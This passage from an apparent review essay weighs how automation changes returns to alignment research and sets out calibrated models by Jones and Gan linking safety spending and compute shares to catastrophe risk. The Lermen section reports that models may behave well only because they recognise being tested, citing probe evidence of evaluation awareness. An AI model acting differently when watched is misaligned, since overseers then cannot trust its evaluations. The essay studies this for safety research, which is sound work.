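Carlsmith also thinks that some alignment research is hard to check, but proposes an order of work that could get round the problem. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a score improved. Capability research has a lot of this.
- In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions, or whether a proof is correct. Much alignment research belongs here.
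- In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are typical cases, and so are theories of agency and the overall argument that a system is safe.

People have a good record of judging normal science but a weak record of judging conceptual research. Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical alignment research first, then use large amounts of it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, agents could test whether physicists who know little string theory can reproduce recent results in the field with help from an AI that has not seen those results. Agents could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which forms of oversight help people find them.

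If the plan works, returns would rise first in interpretability and the empirical parts of scalable oversight. Better oversight would then raise returns in agent foundations and safety assessments, because each unit of AI labour would produce more work that people can trust. Carlsmith thinks, but is not certain, that researchers could build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without first making major conceptual advances.

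Bowkis and colleagues would object to the last step, because an oversight method that works on string theory may fail on a safety assessment, and deciding whether it carries over is itself a fuzzy task. A safety assessment also has to combine related, uncertain pieces of evidence, which existing methods such as debate do not do well. Carlsmith's plan would have stalled at that step if oversight methods kept improving on problems with known answers but people still disagreed as much as before about conceptual work. Anthropic's lack of progress on fuzzy tasks in 2025 is an early sign that this could happen, although it came before agents could do much of the research.

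### Whether capability research gains more

Even a large gain may be too small if AI capabilities advance faster. Lermen expects automation to favour capability research, because its results are easier to score and difficult for a model to fake. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to over 85 percent by early 2026. Alignment researchers mostly lack such measures, and a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Statements that it was being tested appeared in about 1 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29 percent. Alignment also raises questions that have no counterpart in capability research, such as what a model should do when the people it serves give conflicting instructions.

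The difference matters because new models make old alignment results obsolete. Suppose automation doubles the speed of alignment research, but new models arrive four times as often and make results obsolete four times as fast. With a β of 1, the field can then sustain only half as much useful knowledge.

Lermen's argument is strongest for agent foundations and weakest for subareas that have good scores. Carlsmith adds that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments, and that companies have commercial reasons to solve the general problem of evaluating research. The 2026 agent experiments do not settle whether Lermen's asymmetry is large, because the alignment tasks had much weaker baselines than the capability task. A fair comparison would give the same agents equal budgets for alignment and capability problems that experts judged equally hard. If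 the agents made similar progress on both, and the alignment gains held up in independent tests, the asymmetry would be small.

### Agent foundations, a subarea without measures

None of these researchers forecasts every subarea separately, but their arguments imply different curves. The entries below are inferences from those arguments.

| Subarea | More people (Soares) | More AI labour (Leike) | More AI labour (Africa) |
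|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and adversarial robustness | Divides well | Large gain, because attacks give a score | Large gain |
| Alignment training | Divides well | Large gain, if audits are sound | Large gain, until teams run out of good questions |
| Interpretability | Divides fairly well | Gain depends on a good scoring guide | Fast experiments, slower interpretation |
| Scalable oversight | Divides in part | Large gain on tasks with known answers | Moderate gain, because basic questions remain open |
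| Evaluations | Divides well | Test design becomes the scarce task | Fast testing, slow definition of what to test |
| Agent foundations | Divides badly | Small gain until AI improves at fuzzy tasks | Fast proofs, slow choice of definitions |

This disagreement matters most in agent foundations, because the subarea has few researchers and no agreed measure of progress. Soares thinks it deserves far more effort, though he doubts it will succeed. Wentworth thinks the field mostly recruits people who lack the skills to make progress on its hardest problems. A computer can check a proof about an idealised agent, but not whether the agent resembles any system that people will build. A count of proofs could therefore suggest a huge gain from automation even if researchers had made no progress on the main question.

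It may still be possible to measure the productivity of conceptual research after a delay. Carlsmith points out that some conceptual work becomes testable later, as early discussions of deceptive models did once models were capable enough to study. Researchers could collect the main claims from conceptual papers at least five years old, and record how many are now testable and how many of those have held up. Dividing the number of claims that held up by the effort behind them would give a rough estimate of productivity for each period. The estimate would always arrive years late and would miss ideas that shaped other people's work without making a prediction, but it could show whether returns had fallen as the subarea grew, which nobody can tell from the papers alone.

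## Calibrated models of safety effort and catastrophic risk

Some economists avoid the problem of counting alignment results by linking effort directly to the probability of a catastrophe. They calibrate their models by choosing constants that match outside figures, such as the value governments place on a life or a forecaster's estimate of the danger. The answers depend heavily on how fast they assume risk falls as effort grows.

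### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, works out what share of GDP the United States should devote to preventing human extinction by AI. Charles Jones here replaces the growth law with a simpler curve, in which risk falls exponentially towards a floor:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ e^(−αNx)

- δ₀ is the probability of extinction with no spending. The baseline is 1 percent, as a single risk at the end of ten years.
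- φ is the share of that risk that money can remove. The baseline is half, so the risk cannot fall below 0.5 percent.
- x is spending per person and N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending.
- α is the effectiveness of spending. Jones sets it by asking what share of the removable risk a full year of GDP would eliminate, and assumes half.

At these values, spending the first year's worth of GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and the second lowers it to 0.625 percent. Each further year's worth lowers the risk by half as much as the one before. The risk depends only on total spending, so concentrating the work in a short period does not make it less effective.

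Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 years of consumption, and in the baseline gives no weight to future generations. In the January 2025 draft, the best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and rises to 29.5 percent if future people count for as much as another population of today's size.

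Jones also tried 10 million random combinations of plausible values. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the combinations, mostly those in which the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Jones finds that making spending five times less effective than in the baseline is enough to reduce the best share to zero. The next table gives solutions to the same equation for several levels of effectiveness.

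| Removable risk that a year of GDP eliminates | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Extinction risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.00% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 0.54% |

The best share of GDP to spend on reducing risk drops to zero when spending a full year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15 percent of the removable risk. The share also falls when spending is very effective, because the country soon has little removable risk left. A large recommended budget therefore does not show that returns are high.

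A rougher calculation in the same paper gives a much lower figure, 1.8 percent of GDP. It assumes that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by only 0.01 percent of its level. The full model's 15.8 percent depends on returns about 27 times as high, since 1 percent more spending at the baseline optimum lowers the risk by about 0.27 percent of its level.

### Safety knowledge as protection

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, looks at a single AI developer that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened already, is

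hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

- F is capability. It runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work.
- h(F) is state hazard, the danger of having a model of that capability in use. It builds up with every month.
- k(F) is step hazard, the danger of training a more capable model. It depends on how far capability advances, whatever the speed.
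- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard.

Safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. Half of the learning at the usual 5 percent share needs no dedicated computing, for example because staff learn from models already in use. The other half has square-root returns. Doubling the safety share therefore speeds up learning by 21 percent. Putting all the computing power into safety, a twentyfold increase, makes learning 2.74 times as fast. With the constants Gan uses, the hazard at a given capability halves every eight months at the usual share, and every three months if safety gets everything.

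To compare the curves, suppose present effort would halve the risk by a certain date. The next table shows the risk that remains at higher levels of effort, relative to the risk with no safety work. It leaves out Jones's floor. The last column uses the earlier example of a problem of unknown difficulty, where each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

| Effort, relative to present | Exponential (Jones) | Half free, half square root (Gan) | Logarithmic |
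|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 43% | 43% |
| 4 | 6% | 35% | 35% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 27% | 28% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 15% | 18% |

Data on alignment could hardly distinguish Gan's curve from a logarithm over this range. Large increases in effort, which automation might bring, reduce risk far more on Jones's exponential curve than on Gan's. If we measure progress by the number of times the risk halves, 1 percent more effort brings 1 percent more progress on Jones's curve, but only 0.25 percent more on Gan's at the present share, and never more than 0.5 percent.

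### From 75 percent to 51 percent

In Gan's main scenario, a developer uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers. It gets from the first milestone to the last in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe along the way. A regulator can move computing power from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the 18 months.

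With that budget, the developer can maintain a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability to 58 percent. If it instead starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and returns to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its final level, the same budget lowers the probability to 51 percent. Knowledge gained early helps protect against hazards at every later stage, and customers lose less from early cuts because computing power and model quality are still low.

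If the initial probability is 25 percent, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases the total hazard falls by about half, so the relative benefit does not depend on how dangerous AI is to begin with.

The benefit depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan's value for that productivity is based on a guess. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the same example, the probability of catastrophe is about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats this policy as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause gives 40 percent. The fall from 75 to 51 percent is therefore not independent evidence that safety research works. If the forecasters had said 50 percent instead of 40, the final figure would be 58 percent,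 and with 30 percent it would be 43.

The 5 percent safety share is also an assumption. For comparison, Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026. If research accounts for about half of all computing, safety's share of the total is about 3 percent.

### The race between safety and capability

AI agents can speed up both capability research and safety research. The effect on risk depends on which gains more and on how many months the world spends at each level of capability.

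Suppose that without automation a developer would take 24 months to reach some dangerous level, and that safety research halves the hazard every eight months. The hazard would then halve three times in those 24 months. The next table gives the hazard at that level under different amounts of automation, relative to the hazard without automation.

| Capability research | Safety research | Halvings by the end | Step hazard | State hazard |
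|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 3 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 times as fast | no faster | 0.75 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

If both kinds of research speed up equally, the developer knows as much about safety at each level as it would without automation, and it passes through the dangerous levels in a quarter of the time, so the total risk falls. If safety research speeds up only half as much, training each more capable model becomes almost three times as dangerous, but the danger from models already in use still falls slightly.

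If learning follows Gan's formula, safety research needs 49 times as much dedicated effort to become four times as fast. Adding the same proportion of AI agents to safety and capabilities research may therefore not speed up both equally.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes pessimistic assumptions about this race in its main scenario. More computing power and better AI make capability research 28 times as fast over the 18 months, while safety research at a constant share does not speed up. In one variation, safety research also benefits from the growth in computing power, and the probability of catastrophe with no change in policy falls from 75 to 59 percent.

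Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time but also prolongs the exposure to dangerous models. Gan tests a rule that guarantees safety research 25 percent of computing power and gives customers most of the rest. Capability research gets only 7.7 percent, so development takes 30 months instead of 18. At the assumed productivity of safety research, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 59 percentage points. At a quarter of that productivity, the reduction is 15 points. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability by 5 points because the world is exposed to dangerous models for longer.

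A limit on the monthly hazard can raise the total risk even when safety research does some good. In Gan's simulation, the limit raises it by about 20 percentage points when safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed. The developer has to slow down so much to stay under the limit that the many extra months of risk outweigh the lower monthly hazard.

If computing power keeps growing during a pause, the developer also passes through the most dangerous levels faster after resuming. A 12-month pause at the very start therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. This assumes that going faster does not make each step more dangerous, which may well be wrong.

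### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead for alignment research. For example, it could advance as fast as they do until going further would be too dangerous, then stop capability research and put all its AI agents to work on alignment until its rivals catch up.

Even a short lead could allow a great deal of work. Suppose the developer's computers generate 20 million tokens a second, and 100 tokens contribute as much as one second of a human researcher's work. If each agent thinks five times as fast as a person, the computers could run 40,000 agents. The agents work around the clock rather than eight hours a day, so each does 15 months of human work in a month. Together they do 50,000 researcher-years of work a month, while a field of 600 people does 50 researcher-years in the same time.

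How much this achieves depends on crowding. The next table again uses the problem of unknown difficulty, which needs between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years. It ignores earlier work and shows three values of λ: one for no crowding, one commonly assumed for the whole economy, and one estimated for chess software.

| λ | Useful researcher-years per month | Chance of success after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
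|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 3,500 | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| 0.39 | 78 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without crowding, the first month of the lead is worth more than the next eleven combined, so a developer with only a small lead could still do a lot. If λ is the same as for chess software, even a year's work falls just short of the 1,000 researcher-years that the easiest version of the problem requires. In that case, the number of agents that can usefully work in parallel matters far more than the length of the lead.

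The figure of 100 tokens is a guess, and people may need to check the agents' work, which would slow everything down. If someone stole the model, the lead would also end at once. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months, and thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Automation could shorten that time. If the rival's research became four times as fast, catching up would take three months instead of 12.

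The developer must also decide when to pause. In the example above, it waits until its agents are as capable as it can safely make them. In Gan's main scenario, it does better to pause at the start, because AI does not make safety research more productive and knowledge gained early reduces risk from then on. A 12-month pause for safety research at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and starting the pause any later leaves the probability higher.

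Waiting becomes better than pausing immediately if safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies at the end. The best time to pause is then after nine months, which gives a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Neither change alone makes waiting more than marginally better. Both are plausible for alignment, where results go out of date and capable agents could raise productivity by much more than a factor of three.

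Gan also considers a developer that first spends a year on safety alone and then follows its original development path. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it needs only an eighth of it for capability research and can use the rest for safety. This keeps the monthly hazard below about 5 percent as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed value, no division of computing power can keep the hazard that low without delaying development by more than a year.

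### Results with steeper diminishing returns

Both models use a curve whose exponent can be changed. On Jones's curve, the number of halvings is proportional to total spending, an exponent of 1. The first two columns of results below replace spending with a power of spending, so that later money achieves less. Spending one full year of GDP still eliminates half of the removable risk in one column and a tenth in the other. The last column changes the exponent in Gan's formula, which is originally a square root, and holds the safety share at 14.8 percent.

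| Exponent | Best share of GDP, baseline | Best share of GDP, less effective spending | Probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 0 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 8.6% | 0.9% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 4.5% | 0.8% | 68% |

Jones's main conclusion, that a country should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, still holds at the baseline values, although the best share falls by almost three-quarters to 4.5 percent. The finding that a country should spend nothing when spending is ineffective no longer holds, because with an exponent below 1 the first dollars achieve so much that some spending is always worthwhile. Such high early returns may be unrealistic too, since a field that needs a critical mass gets little from its first dollars.

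The benefit in Gan's scenario depends almost entirely on the exponent. Tripling the safety share lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 32, 58 or 68 percent, depending on the exponent used. Anyone who quotes only the middle figure to argue for more safety computing leaves out most of the uncertainty.

Steeper diminishing returns strengthen the case for slowing down. Half of the learning in Gan's model needs only time, so a slower pace still helps when extra computing power does not. At the usual exponent of 0.5, taking computing power from customers is better than taking it from capability research, if customers can use the computing power that capability research frees at the end. At an exponent of 0.2, Gan finds the two options about equally good.

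Neither Jones nor Gan estimated these exponents from data on alignment research. Jones chose a range for the effectiveness of spending, and Gan chose the square root (an exponent of 0.5) and the share of learning that needs no computing. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. A developer could begin to measure this by doubling the computing power of some safety teams and recording how much faster independent assessors' estimates of the hazard fall. In Gan's model, this doubling would speed up learning by 50 percent if the exponent were 1, 21 percent if it were 0.5, and 9 percent if it were 0.25.
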